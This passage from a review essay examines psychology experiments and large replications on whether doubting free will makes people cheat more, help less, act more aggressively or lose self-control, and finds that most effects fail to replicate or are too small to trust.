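Vohs and Schooler also got mixed results when they studied cheating again with other researchers. Schooler and colleagues describe three new tests. In the first, 59 people read statements or news articles about free will, or a neutral text, and then rolled dice in a task that let them cheat. This time the anti-free-will statements had no effect. People who read pro-free-will statements cheated a little less, but the difference was only borderline significant. Each of the five conditions had about 12 people, so chance could easily have changed the results.

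In the second test, 184 people online read either Jerry Coyne's essay against free will or a neutral text. The researchers told them to spend ten minutes on anagrams but gave them a button to leave early. Readers of Coyne's essay left significantly sooner. Schooler and colleagues treat leaving early as cheating, but this measure has the same weakness as the space bar, because people may quit out of boredom.

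The third test was a better measure of dishonesty. It was part of the experiment in which Crick's passage lowered belief only when people thought they were in two separate studies. The researchers asked the 414 participants to guess the results of coin flips, then showed them the results and paid them for each guess they said was right. Even people who thought the studies were separate claimed only slightly more correct guesses after reading the passage, and the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that some participants may have thought they would get the full payment anyway.

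These experiments led to an explanation for why others might have failed. In 2008, Vohs and Schooler told students that the reading and the test belonged to two unrelated studies, but left this out of the published paper. Anyone who followed the paper closely would therefore have missed a step that seems to matter for changing people's beliefs. In 2014, Vohs and Schooler still thought the evidence supported a link between the belief and cheating. They cited Trager, Vallacher and Sherman, who reported in 2013 that they had replicated the effect twice, using a measure of each person's own cheating.

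### The large replication projects

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a network of psychologists, published the results of its attempts to repeat 100 studies from leading psychology journals. Only 36% of the attempts to reproduce a significant result succeeded. Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla tried to repeat Vohs and Schooler's study, the most cited of the 100. They had planned to repeat its second experiment but, according to Replication Index, chose the first after learning from Vohs and Schooler that the true effect in the second was smaller than the published one.

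They tested 58 people and found no significant difference in cheating (*t* = 0.77, *p* = .44) and no change in belief in free will. The difference in cheating was about 0.2 standard deviations, in the same direction as in the original study. With 58 people, they would have detected an effect as large as the original about nine times out of ten, but would usually have missed a small one. Their result is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but not against a small one.

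*Another failure to replicate a much-cited study on free will and cheating* (2015), a post on Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes a *New York Times* report suggesting that the replication may have failed because its participants engaged less closely with the passage than the original students did. Coyne rejects free will himself and was pleased that the study failed to replicate. But he also reasonably doubts that cheating a few minutes after reading a passage can tell us much about long-term behaviour, even if the effect is real.

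Before the Open Science Collaboration collected its data, the original researchers for 11 of the 100 studies raised concerns about the design of the replications that the replication teams did not fully resolve. Vohs and Schooler's study was one of the 11. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur et al., 2020) tested whether these concerns explained the failures to replicate. For ten of the studies, laboratories used both the earlier replication method and a new one that experts had reviewed before anyone collected data.

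Buttrick and colleagues (2020) report the part on free will in *Many Labs 5: Registered Replication of Vohs and Schooler*. They tested 279 people at four sites with the method of Embley's team and 342 people at five sites with the revised one. Critics had suspected that Crick's text was too hard to understand and that the original questionnaire was unreliable, so in the revised version people rewrote an easier text instead of just reading one, and they answered a better questionnaire.

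With all 621 people combined, the messages changed belief in free will by 0.06 standard deviations and cheating by 0.08, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval for cheating runs from −0.08 to 0.22, so the data are consistent with no effect or a small one, but not with one as large as the 0.88 found in the original study. People who believed less in free will were also no more likely to cheat.

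### Five more studies

Some of the most useful evidence comes from researchers who had no obvious wish to discredit the original finding. Thomas Nadelhoffer had worked with Vohs and Schooler on the 2014 experiments, and he and his colleagues say they had expected to find a link. *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies, four of them preregistered, with Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk.

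They begin by reviewing earlier work in which several teams, including Monroe, Brady and Malle, tested the same idea with other methods. These teams either could not change people's belief in free will or found that changing it did not consistently affect moral behaviour.

Nadelhoffer's team used two of their five studies only to test whether reading anti-free-will statements changes belief in free will. In the first, 162 people saw each statement for 30 seconds, and belief did not fall among those who read the anti-free-will statements. In the second, 804 people had the original one minute per statement. Belief fell, but by only 0.13 standard deviations on the FAD-Plus, and the team had decided beforehand that anything below 0.20 was too small to be of interest. Agreement with the single statement "I have free will" fell further, from 83 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100.

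In the other three studies, participants had a chance to cheat. They were told they were taking an intelligence test, and answered 15 questions from American admissions tests with pencil and paper. They then saw the correct answers and reported how many they had got right, knowing that nobody could check. The ten highest scorers would each win $10, with a random draw if more than ten claimed full marks.

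Nadelhoffer's team used Crick's passages in Study 2, which had 283 participants. They told participants they were in two unrelated studies, because Vohs and Schooler had said privately that this seemed to make a difference. Reading the passage against free will did not change participants' belief in free will, and those who read it claimed slightly fewer correct answers than the comparison group (9.52 against 10.34).

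The researchers wondered whether the long questionnaire about free will between the reading and the test had weakened the passage's influence, so in Study 3 they gave 268 new people the test straight after the reading. Again the two groups did not differ in belief or cheating, and they gave similar answers to six questions about business ethics, on subjects such as nepotism and misleading marketing.

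For Study 5 they combined the statements, which had managed to change belief a little, with the same test, and recruited enough people to detect a small effect. The final sample was 982. Belief in free will fell by 0.15 standard deviations on the FAD-Plus and by about 7 points on the 100-point scale. Yet people who had read the anti-free-will statements claimed 9.88 correct answers on average, compared with 10.11 for the others. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

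The table compares these experiments with the original. A positive number in the last column means that people cheated more after the anti-free-will message. Where the researchers did not report a usable effect size, the table gives one calculated from their averages or test statistics.

| Experiment | People | Did belief in free will fall? | Difference in cheating (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohs and Schooler, Experiment 1 | 30 | Yes | 0.88 |
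| Zwaan, online | 150 | No | −0.23 |
| Zwaan, laboratory | 60 | Not stated in his post | 0.23 |
| Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla | 58 | No | 0.20 |
| Buttrick and colleagues | 621 | No | 0.08 |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, Study 2 | 283 | No | −0.22 |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, Study 3 | 268 | No | −0.10 |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, Study 5 | 982 | Slightly | −0.07 |

In three of the seven replications people cheated a little more after the message, and in four they cheated a little less, a split we would expect if the message made no difference. Counts of failed replications can include the same data twice. FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three failures, but two of them report the same Many Labs data.

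### When belief stays the same, and when it changes

In most of these replications, the message did not change what people believed about free will. The replications are strong evidence that reading a page by Crick does not reliably make people cheat, but they are a poor test of whether losing the belief in free will would.

The experiments also provide some indirect evidence about the belief itself. In the 2008 study, the students with the weakest belief in free will cheated most. Neither Zwaan nor Buttrick and colleagues found this pattern. Such comparisons can mislead, because people who doubt free will may differ from others in many ways, but the lack of a link is some evidence against the theory that doubting free will makes people cheat.

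Study 5 is more informative because belief did change, though by very little. In the 2008 experiment, belief in free will fell by 1.20 standard deviations and cheating rose by 0.88. If the two always moved in that proportion, the fall of 0.15 in Study 5 should have raised cheating by about 0.11. A study of 982 people would detect such a small rise only about four times in ten, so the lack of a significant result means little by itself. But the group whose belief was lowered cheated slightly less, and the margin of error for the difference runs from −0.19 to 0.06, so even a rise of 0.11 looks unlikely. The coin-flip experiment by Schooler and colleagues is consistent with this.

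The original claim can still be defended, because most participants in Nadelhoffer's studies may have had little reason to cheat, whatever they had read. In the 2008 study, students earned a dollar for each answer they falsely claimed to have gotten right. In Nadelhoffer's studies, people were rewarded only if they claimed a score high enough to reach the top ten, so someone who reported 12 correct answers instead of 9 probably got nothing except a more flattering result on an intelligence test.

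Unlike Vohs and Schooler, Nadelhoffer's team also had no group whose answers the researchers marked themselves, so we cannot tell how much cheating there was to begin with. The statements may have made participants try less hard and cheat slightly more, in which case the two effects could have cancelled out in the scores participants reported.

Frith's account could also explain the lack of a clear overall effect, since cynics about human nature might have cheated more and optimists less. Nadelhoffer's team did not measure these views in Study 5, so the two effects could have cancelled out. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had done so almost exactly in study after study, and there was little sign of such a balance among the students in 2008.

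Schooler himself helped to test the idea on a larger scale. He co-wrote *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* with Genschow, Cracco and others, and their meta-analysis found no reliable effect on behaviour.

The remaining objection is that most of the large studies took place online, where people may read less carefully and feel less involved than in a laboratory. Nadelhoffer's team excluded people who failed an attention check, and they point out that other researchers have reproduced many demanding laboratory tasks on Mechanical Turk. They would still like to see the experiment repeated with students in person, but they argue that the online setting is closer to the situation that worried people, since most people who encounter the claim that free will is an illusion do so at home on a computer.

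## Does believing in free will make people more helpful and less hostile?

A year after the cheating experiments, Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall's *Prosocial benefits of feeling free* (2009) reported three studies suggesting that doubting free will also makes people less helpful and more aggressive. By October 2022 other researchers had cited the paper 646 times, but nobody had replicated it.

### Scenarios, volunteering and hot sauce

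Baumeister's team reasoned that kindness takes self-control. Someone who stops to help a stranger has to overcome the wish to get home, and an angry person has to hold back an insult. The team suggested that people who believe in free will are more willing to stop, think and make the effort, while people who doubt it rely more on automatic impulses, which the team expected to be selfish.

In the first experiment, 64 students each read one of three sets of 15 statements, which supported free will, denied it or had nothing to do with it. They then read about six situations in which someone needed help, such as a homeless person asking for money or someone asking to use their phone, and rated from 1 to 9 how likely they would be to help. Students who had read the statements against free will said they were less likely to help than students in either other group.

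With about 21 students per group, two groups had to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance. That is a surprisingly large effect, since such messages change belief in free will itself by only 0.29 standard deviations on average. The students were also only predicting what they would do, and people tend to overstate their own generosity.

The second study measured people's existing belief in free will instead of using a message to change it. The researchers told 52 people about Katie Banks, a student who was looking after her siblings alone because their parents had died in a car crash, and asked how many hours they would be willing to help her. People who believed more strongly in free will offered more hours, even after the researchers accounted for their mood. In a sample this size, a correlation must reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant.

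The third study measured aggression by asking participants to decide how much hot sauce a stranger would have to eat. Psychologists sometimes use this task because they cannot let volunteers hit each other. Participants who had been led to doubt free will served more than the others did, although they knew the stranger disliked spicy food. Of the three studies, this one came closest to measuring real behaviour towards another person.

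### A link with helping, and a stronger one with the soul

FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one replication of *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free* and counts it as successful. That replication is *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will*, by Oliver Genschow, who also led the meta-analysis. His team thought that people who believe in free will might be more helpful even if a short message is too weak to reveal it. So in five studies they measured belief in free will, determinism and dualism with the Free Will Inventory, without trying to change anyone's beliefs, and looked at how the scores were related to helping.

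The table shows the correlations between each belief and helping.

| Study | People | Measure of helping | Free will | Dualism | Determinism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 355 | Likelihood of helping in ten situations | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 359 | Hours offered to a researcher who needed volunteers | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 253 | Hours offered to Katie Banks | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 251 | Hours offered to Katie Banks | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
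| 5 | 249 | How often people said they had helped others in the past | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| All five | 1,467 | | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Overall, people who believed more strongly in free will were slightly more helpful. The correlation was 0.14, which means the belief accounts for about 2% of the differences in helping, compared with about 7% for dualism. When the team analyzed all the beliefs and people's mood together, belief in free will no longer predicted helping in any of the five studies. Dualism still did in all five, though only just in Study 4. People who believe in free will may therefore offer more help partly because they are also more likely to believe in a soul.

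Genschow's team speculates that dualists help others because they think it is good for their immortal souls, which would make their motive partly selfish. If so, we might expect religious people to be more helpful too, but in Study 4, the only study that measured religiosity, they offered no more hours than anyone else.

The pooled figures depend heavily on Study 5, where, oddly, the people who reported helping most were those who believed most strongly in determinism. One possible reason is that no item in the Free Will Inventory is reverse-scored, so someone who tends to give high ratings whatever the question will score high on all three beliefs, and probably on past helping as well. Genschow's team acknowledges the problem but replies that this habit would not explain why dualism still predicted helping after they accounted for the other beliefs. However, the other scales are imperfect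 measures of the habit, so accounting for them cannot remove all of its effect. Without Study 5, the average correlation, weighted by sample size, is about 0.08 for free will and 0.17 for dualism.

The replication supports much less of the original paper than the word "successful" suggests. Genschow's team modelled Study 1 on the experiment with the 15 statements but left out the statements, so the study could not test whether doubting free will makes people less helpful. The correlations do not rule out that helping others strengthens people's belief in a soul. The team did not study aggression, and four of the five studies relied on what people said they would do. Even the weak correlation may not be reliable, because Crone and Levy's four studies in *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?* found no link between belief in free will and moral behaviour.

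### Helping that costs something

An experiment by Schooler and colleagues also tested whether an anti-free-will message reduces real help. In it, 45 people read a news article for or against free will, or an unrelated text. Someone working for the researchers then pretended to be confused and asked for help, while the researchers secretly timed how long each participant spent helping. The article against free will weakened participants' belief in free will but did not affect how long they helped. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

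In *Free to help?*, Harms, Liket and colleagues (2017) had 108 Americans on Mechanical Turk read either a *New Scientist* article arguing that neuroscience disproves free will or one about sustainable energy. Participants then made 24 choices about how to split real money with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor families in Africa. For example, they could keep 80 tokens and give 20, or keep 20 and give 80. Each token was worth a cent, and the researchers paid out one of the choices, picked at random.

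The article lowered belief in free will by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. It had no significant effect on generosity. People who read it chose the more generous option 1.6 percentage points less often, or 5.8 points less often after the same kind of adjustment, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

The results looked different when the researchers separated religious from non-religious participants. Non-religious people chose the generous option 21 percentage points less often after reading the article against free will. Religious people chose it 9 points more often, but this difference was not significant. Harms and colleagues suggest that religious people feel a duty to help the poor that doubts about free will do not weaken. Their only evidence for this is slight, a borderline result in which religious participants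 were about 10 points more likely to say that one ought to help the poor.

Only 53 participants were non-religious, and by chance they made up 63% of one reading group and 37% of the other. The result may be a real exception or an accident of the small sample. Even if it is real, it would help explain why a message might affect some people, but it would not show that doubting free will makes people in general less generous.

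### Ten seconds to decide

Baumeister's explanation assumes that people are selfish by default and have to work at being kind. Protzko, Ouimette and Schooler (2016), in *Believing there is no free will corrupts intuitive cooperation*, questioned that assumption. They asked whether an anti-free-will message gives people a conscious excuse for selfishness or changes their first impulse.

The researchers used a public goods game, in which four players each receive 50 cents and decide how much to put into a common pot. The researchers double the pot and divide it equally among the players. If everyone puts in everything, each player ends up with a dollar. But a player gets back only half a cent for each cent she contributes, so she always makes more by keeping her money, whatever the others contribute.

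The 144 participants first read either an article against free will or one about nuclear energy, supposedly for a separate study of reading and mood. Half then had ten seconds to read the rules and decide, and the rest had to wait at least ten seconds before deciding. Protzko and colleagues reasoned that if the message against free will works as an excuse, it should affect people who have time to think of the excuse.

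They found the reverse. People who had time to think gave about 34 cents whichever article they had read. Among those in a hurry, readers of the article against free will gave 28 cents and readers of the other article gave 40, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations (margin of error 0.20 to 1.14). Those who had read that free will is an illusion rated their belief in free will at 77 out of 100, compared with 87 for the others, and their mood was no worse. In *Telling people there is no free will makes them behave unethically*, a short summary of the study, Protzko concludes that the selfish impulse lasts only a few seconds, so the public can safely learn about the science of free will.

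That is reassuring only if the result is real. The researchers preregistered their methods, but each of the four groups had only about 36 people, and the result would have seemed to support one of the two theories whether the hurried or the unhurried participants turned selfish.

Psychologists also disagree about whether people's first impulse is to cooperate. In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, Cone and Rand (2014) report that hurrying made people more generous when the game was presented as a competition, but not when it was presented in the standard way. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) reports that extreme time pressure made people less cooperative in a similar two-player game. It criticises earlier studies for letting players study the instructions for as long as they liked before the clock started. Protzko's team avoided that problem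 by including the time for reading the instructions in the ten seconds. But people who read the rules that fast may not realise that giving costs them money, so some of the quick generosity may have been confusion.

### Prejudice

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Belief in Free Will on Prejudice*, extended Baumeister's reasoning to hostility between ethnic groups. Other studies had linked poor self-control to prejudice, so Zhao's team predicted that people who believe in free will would do more to restrain their own prejudice. In their first study, of 70 Han Chinese students in Beijing, those who believed more strongly in free will wanted less social distance from Tibetans (a correlation of −0.32).

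In their second study, 34 Han students read six statements, summarised them and recalled experiences that supported them. Half read statements in favour of free will and half read statements such as "The future has already been determined by fate". Then, in another room and supposedly for a different study, they rated their feelings towards Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, from 1 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm). The free will group averaged 74 and the fate group 60, a difference of 0.86 standard deviations.

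In the third study, the lead author approached 63 white travellers at airports in Cape Town, Dubai and Beijing and on the flights between them. The travellers read an invented passage, attributed to *Science*, that described deliberate self-control as either useful or useless, then answered questions about Black people. Those who read that it was useful expressed attitudes 0.82 standard deviations more favourable than the others.

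Neither experiment had a neutral group, so we cannot tell whether one message reduced prejudice or the other increased it. Zhao's team checked that the travellers had understood the passage, but not whether it had changed their belief in free will. The students who read about fate were taught fatalism rather than given an argument against free will. The researchers acknowledge that the messages may have changed only how willing people were to express prejudice they already had.

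Zhao's team also points out that belief in free will could have the opposite effect. Someone who thinks people freely choose how they live may blame a minority for being poor or badly educated, and dislike them more. The team expected this only when people judge particular actions, but their questions were about groups in general. If they are right, the effect could depend on how the question is worded.

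### Shocks for five cents

All the experiments so far found either that doubting free will made people less kind or that it had no overall effect. In *The Influence of (Dis)belief in Free Will on Immoral Behavior*, Caspar, Vuillaume and colleagues (2017) also expected it to make people less kind. Forty volunteers in Brussels, in same-sex pairs, each read one of the two pages by Francis Crick. One partner then sat at a keyboard opposite the other and had 60 chances to give them a painful electric shock on the hand, earning five cents for each shock. The partners swapped places halfway through the session.

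People who had read that free will is an illusion gave an average of 31 shocks out of 60, compared with 41 for the others. The reduction came entirely from the women. The published test statistics imply that women gave about 31 fewer shocks after reading the page against free will and men gave about 10 more, although the difference among men was not significant.

Caspar and colleagues report the effect on women as 6.55 standard deviations, which cannot be right. Their *t* was 6.46 with ten women in each group, which gives an effect of 6.46 × √(2/10) ≈ 2.9 standard deviations. Even that is far too large to believe as the effect of reading a short passage, because it would mean that almost every woman who read one passage gave fewer shocks than almost every woman who read the other.

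One reason may be that partners copied each other. People who received many shocks gave many when their turn came, so the two partners' totals were not independent. The study had only ten pairs of women, five for each page, and one harsh or gentle person could influence two results. The analysis treated each person as a separate observation, the same kind of mistake Vohs and Schooler made with the shared envelopes of coins. The team measured beliefs a few days before the session and does not report measuring them again, so we also don't know whether Crick's page changed them.

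Caspar and colleagues suggest that people who doubt free will see others as less responsible, and so have less reason to take revenge. Similarly, *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* (2026) reports that people who believe more strongly in free will judge everyday wrongdoing more harshly. But revenge cannot explain the whole difference in Brussels, because the difference was similar among volunteers who gave shocks before receiving any.

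Caspar's team also measured the sense of agency with Haggard's method, which asks people to estimate the time between pressing a key and hearing a tone. The interval seemed longer when the experimenter ordered them to press a particular key than when they chose for themselves (494 milliseconds against 443). Reading Crick's page made no difference to these estimates. One version of Frith's account would suggest that the message reduced shocks by making people feel less in control of their actions, but the team found no sign of this with Haggard's method.

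### Could one mechanism explain all of this?

Baumeister's explanation fits his own studies and Zhao's but conflicts with Protzko's. If kindness takes effort and the message stops people from making that effort, the message should matter most when people have time. In the public goods game, it mattered only when people had almost no time to decide. Among people who had not read the message, those in a hurry were more generous than those with time to think, so generosity does not seem to have required much effort.

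Protzko's explanation is that the message makes people's first impulse selfish until they have time to correct it. This fits the other studies no better. Baumeister's students could think about the six situations, yet they still became less willing to help. In the study by Harms and colleagues, which Protzko co-wrote, people had ten seconds for each choice, but the message had no reliable effect on the group as a whole. Caspar's volunteers pressed the key whenever they were ready, and the women became gentler.

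Doubting free will might make people both less willing to make an effort and less inclined to blame others. This would reduce both kindness towards strangers in need and hostility towards people who had done something wrong. The idea is reasonable, and researchers could test it by pairing some participants with a partner who has treated them badly and others with a partner who has done nothing. But it does not explain why the women in Caspar's study were gentler before anyone had shocked them, or why the men were not.

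A combined theory is also hard to refute unless its supporters say in advance which mechanism should have the stronger effect in each situation. Frith's account is similarly hard to refute because its predictions depend on what people think about human nature, which none of these teams measured.

The exceptions are also different in each experiment.

| Experiment | People | Effect of the message on everyone | Where the effect was clearest |
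|---|---|---|---|
| Protzko and colleagues | 144 | No significant change in giving | People in a hurry gave less |
| Harms and colleagues | 108 | No significant change in giving | Non-religious people gave less |
| Caspar and colleagues | 40 | Fewer shocks | Women gave far fewer shocks |

If a message had no effect and researchers looked at ten separate groups, there would be about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one group would show a significant effect by luck. These teams had reasons for choosing the groups they did, and Protzko's team had planned its comparison in advance. But no theory proposed so far predicts that hurry, lack of religion and being a woman should all matter, or that women should become kinder while hurried people and nonreligious people become meaner.

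Chance, along with small-study bias, is a simpler explanation for most of these findings, because the samples were small enough to produce large differences in either direction. It would also fit the pooled results, in which Genschow and colleagues found no reliable effect of the messages on antisocial behaviour. A small influence on helping could still exist. Detecting it would take a large preregistered experiment that gives people a real chance to help, at some sacrifice to themselves, and measures belief in the soul as well as belief in free will.

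## Does doubting free will weaken self-control and independent choice?

Baumeister argued that doubting free will made people less helpful and more aggressive because they stopped making the effort to control themselves. If so, a message against free will should weaken self-control even when nobody else is involved. From 2011, psychologists mainly in Padua and Ghent tested this with tasks that take a second or two, often while recording brain activity.

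### Brain activity before a movement

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Before a person makes a voluntary movement, such as pressing a button whenever she feels like it, the EEG shows a slowly growing negative voltage called the readiness potential, which can begin two seconds beforehand. This voltage is weak or absent before involuntary movements such as tics. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* describes an experiment in which it was also smaller before finger movements that people made without noticing.

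Davide Rigoni's doctoral thesis, *Experiencing free will*, divides the wave into two parts. The early part, which ends about half a second before the movement, is larger when the person is more intentionally involved in the action. The later part depends more on the movement itself, for example how precise or complicated it is.

The readiness potential became famous through Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s. Volunteers watched a dot travel round a clock face, moved a hand whenever they liked, and then reported where the dot had been when they first intended to move. They placed the intention about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but the wave had begun 300 to 800 milliseconds before that. Some scientists cite this as evidence that free will is an illusion. Rigoni doubts that neuroscience can settle the question, and researchers still disagree about what the wave means.

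*Inducing Disbelief in Free Will Alters Brain Correlates of Preconscious Motor Preparation* (2011), by Rigoni, Simone Kühn, Giuseppe Sartori and Marcel Brass, reports that the readiness potential was smaller in people who had read that free will is an illusion. The study tested 30 people aged 18 to 24. Half read Crick's page against free will and half read his page about consciousness, and then everyone did a version of Libet's task with 120 button presses. *Debunking people's belief in free will takes the intention out of their movements* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that the difference was in the early part of the readiness potential, between about 1,300 and 400 milliseconds before the press, and was greater among people who reported less belief in free will.

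The team suggested that people put less intention into their movements when they doubt free will, but said they did not know how this would happen. Rigoni offered a reason in the Association for Psychological Science's press release about the study, *Does Belief in Free Will Lead to Action?*: "If we are not free, it makes no sense to put effort into actions". This is closer to fatalism than to determinism, so readers of Crick's page who reasoned this way may have become more fatalistic as well as more doubtful of free will.

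The smaller wave has other possible explanations. In another experiment in Rigoni's thesis, 13 people had a larger readiness potential when they paid attention to their intention to press a button than when they paid attention to the press itself. People who found Crick's argument distracting might have had a smaller wave because they were thinking about something else. The wave also grows with the force of the movement, as *The Way We Do the Things We Do* points out, although we would expect force to matter more for the later part of the wave.

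Even if the team is right about the cause, the experiment did not test self-control. Nobody had an impulse to resist, and both groups pressed the button as instructed.

### Holding back

In *Reducing self-control by weakening belief in free will* (Rigoni, Kühn and colleagues, 2012), participants pressed a button to stop a marble rolling down a ramp. On some trials, they could choose whether to press the button or hold back at the last moment. Those who had read statements against free will held back less often than the others, and rated their responses as less deliberate and more impulsive.

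The ratings are weak evidence because they may reflect a demand effect. It is also unclear whether pressing the button showed poor self-control, since participants could choose either option and gained nothing by holding back.

Lynn, Van Dessel and Brass (2013), in *The influence of high-level beliefs on self-regulatory engagement*, used pain to give participants a real urge to resist. A device heated the inside of each participant's wrist to a temperature she had earlier rated as painful, and then a shape on the screen signalled what she should do. On a quarter of the trials she had to press a button at once, which stopped the heat, and on another quarter she had to endure it for two seconds. On the remaining half she could choose, though the researchers asked her to pick each option about equally often. Before each trial, participants read either a statement such as "scientists tell us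 that people have no free will" or a neutral one, such as a statement about the size of an ostrich's eye.

When people could choose, both groups endured the heat about equally often (42% of the time after the statements against free will and 41% after the neutral ones), so the result of the marble experiment did not reappear. Lynn's team suggests this is because their experiment had equal numbers of trials on which people had to press and had to endure, which kept participants from getting into the habit of doing either. If so, the marble experiment may have measured how strongly people stuck to a habit of pressing.

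The team did find a difference in speed when people chose to stop the heat. Those who had read the statements against free will took 871 milliseconds to press the button, compared with 748 for the others, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. When the shape was their cue to press, the two groups were about equally fast (582 and 552 milliseconds). Lynn and colleagues conclude that doubting free will weakens people's engagement in actions they choose, but not in actions they are told to take.

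This conclusion requires the gap between the groups to be significantly larger on the free choices than on the instructed ones, and it was not (*p* = 0.10). The sample was also very small. Of the 48 people who finished the experiment, 26 said they had needed no effort to endure the heat, so the team analysed only the 25 who had given high enough pain ratings. The team describes the study as exploratory.

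The slower responses are also hard to interpret as a loss of self-control. Someone with poor self-control would presumably stop the pain sooner or more often, but these participants endured it slightly longer before pressing. Fatalism may have made people more passive, since only a third of the statements against free will denied it directly and the rest were about scientific determinism and fate.

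### Slowing down after a mistake

Most people respond a little more slowly just after making a mistake, as Logan and Crump's typists did. Many psychologists think this post-error slowing is a sign of self-control, because people should become more careful after a mistake.

In 2013 Rigoni, Wilquin, Brass and Burle reported that a message against free will reduces this slowing. They used the Simon task, in which people press a left or right key according to the colour of a circle and ignore which side of the screen it appears on. Participants did the task once, then returned a week later and did it again after reading one of Crick's two pages. Relative to the other group, those who read the page against free will slowed down less after errors than they had the week before. Larger falls in belief in free will went with larger falls in slowing. The team thought that doubting free will had made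 people less motivated to regulate their behaviour.

Rigoni, Pourtois and Brass (2014), in *Why should I care?*, looked for the same effect in the brain. An EEG shows a sharp negative wave, called the error-related negativity, within about a tenth of a second of a mistake. Thirty people had to press the space bar quickly when an arrow turned green, but not when it turned turquoise or changed direction. They did this before and after reading one of Crick's pages.

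The brain wave shrank from 11.4 to 8.5 microvolts in the 15 people who read that free will is an illusion, and barely changed in the other 15 (11.1 and 11.4 microvolts). The message did not affect a later wave that researchers link to awareness of having made an error. It also did not affect the number of mistakes or how much people slowed down after them. Rigoni and colleagues suggest that they found no effect on slowing because they had adjusted the speed of the task for each person, which would have hidden differences between the groups.

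The two groups did not differ significantly in belief in free will after the reading either (64.5 against 68.7 on a combined score from the FAD-Plus, *p* = 0.23). Among those who read the page against free will, weaker belief was correlated with a smaller wave, as the team had expected. In the other group the correlation ran in the opposite direction but was not significant.

A smaller wave may not be bad. People with anxiety disorders tend to have a larger one, and drugs that reduce anxiety make it smaller. Reminders of religion also shrink it in people who firmly believe in God. The readers of Crick's page against free will may therefore have been less troubled by their mistakes, and there is some sign they were in a slightly better mood. Mood did not predict the size of the wave among these readers, but with 15 people the team could easily have missed a connection.

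### Repeating the experiment with 400 people

In *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* (2020), Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated the 2013 experiment on slowing after errors. Marcel Brass worked on both studies. The team preregistered the replication and planned to test up to 400 students, recruited online, stopping earlier if the evidence became strong enough in either direction. It didn't, so they tested all 400, with 200 in each group.

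Each participant did four blocks of 96 trials of the Simon task, read one of Crick's two pages, did four more blocks, and then completed the Free Will Inventory. The researchers measured slowing after errors in two ways. The original method compares all responses that follow errors with all responses that follow correct answers, but it can mislead if people speed up or slow down during the session. The researchers therefore relied mainly on a second method, which compares the response just after an error with the one just before it.

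Crick's page changed people's beliefs about as much as it had in 2013. Its readers scored 4.25 out of 7 for belief in free will, compared with 4.58 for the other group, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. They also believed less in dualism (by 0.33) and slightly more in determinism (by 0.20).

The message made no detectable difference to behaviour. Slowing fell from 123 to 78 milliseconds during the session as people got used to the task, but by about the same amount in both groups. The data were about seven times more likely if the message had no effect than if it had one. The original method gave the same result. With 200 people per group, the team had about an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so they can rule out a large effect more confidently than a very small one.

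For technical reasons, the researchers tested the whole comparison group before the anti-free-will group instead of assigning people at random. The anti-free-will group was already faster and less accurate before reading anything. The researchers also excluded 39 people from that group for not reading the text properly, but only 16 from the comparison group. These weaknesses matter less than they might because the researchers compared each person's slowing before and after the reading. The results also stayed the same when they removed another 34 people who had read suspiciously fast.

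The page changed participants' beliefs even though they were at home and did everything in one session instead of returning after a week. Anyone who objects that these differences kept the page from changing behaviour would have to explain why they did not also keep it from changing beliefs.

A more basic problem is that people may not have slowed down out of caution. They made more mistakes after an error than after a correct answer (7.7% against 5.1%), which suggests that errors distracted them. Eben and colleagues point out that the original experiment used the same timing and produced similar speeds and error rates, so it would have the same problem.

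### Less control, or stronger impulses?

A person can give in to temptation because her control is weak or because her impulse is strong. Katzir and Genschow (2022), in *Automatic or controlled*, tested which of these an anti-free-will message affects. Their study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data.

They tested 204 people in Britain, online. In each trial, a red or green circle or triangle appeared in one of the four squares of a grid. A symbol told participants whether to respond to its colour, its shape, whether it was at the top or bottom, or whether it was on the left or right. The relevant feature changed every time, but participants always used the same two keys. From the response times, the researchers calculated three measures:

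- **Congruency effect.** People are slower when the features they should ignore call for the other key. Either weak control or strong automatic responses would increase this effect.
- **Backward inhibition.** People are slower when they return to a feature they have only just stopped using, as in colour, shape, colour. They have suppressed it in order to switch, so a larger effect means more control.
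- **Competitor rule suppression.** People are slower to use a rule that interfered with their previous answer, because they had to suppress it then. Here too, a larger effect means more control.

The message should increase the congruency effect whether it weakened control or only strengthened impulses, but it should reduce the other two only if it weakened control.

Katzir and Genschow tried to change people's beliefs about free will by having them read a short text and then relate ten statements to their own lives. The method worked unusually well. People who had argued against free will scored 3.79 out of 7 for belief in it, compared with 4.65 for those who had argued in favour, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. Participants answered the questionnaire after the task, so the difference had lasted throughout it. No participant guessed the hypothesis.

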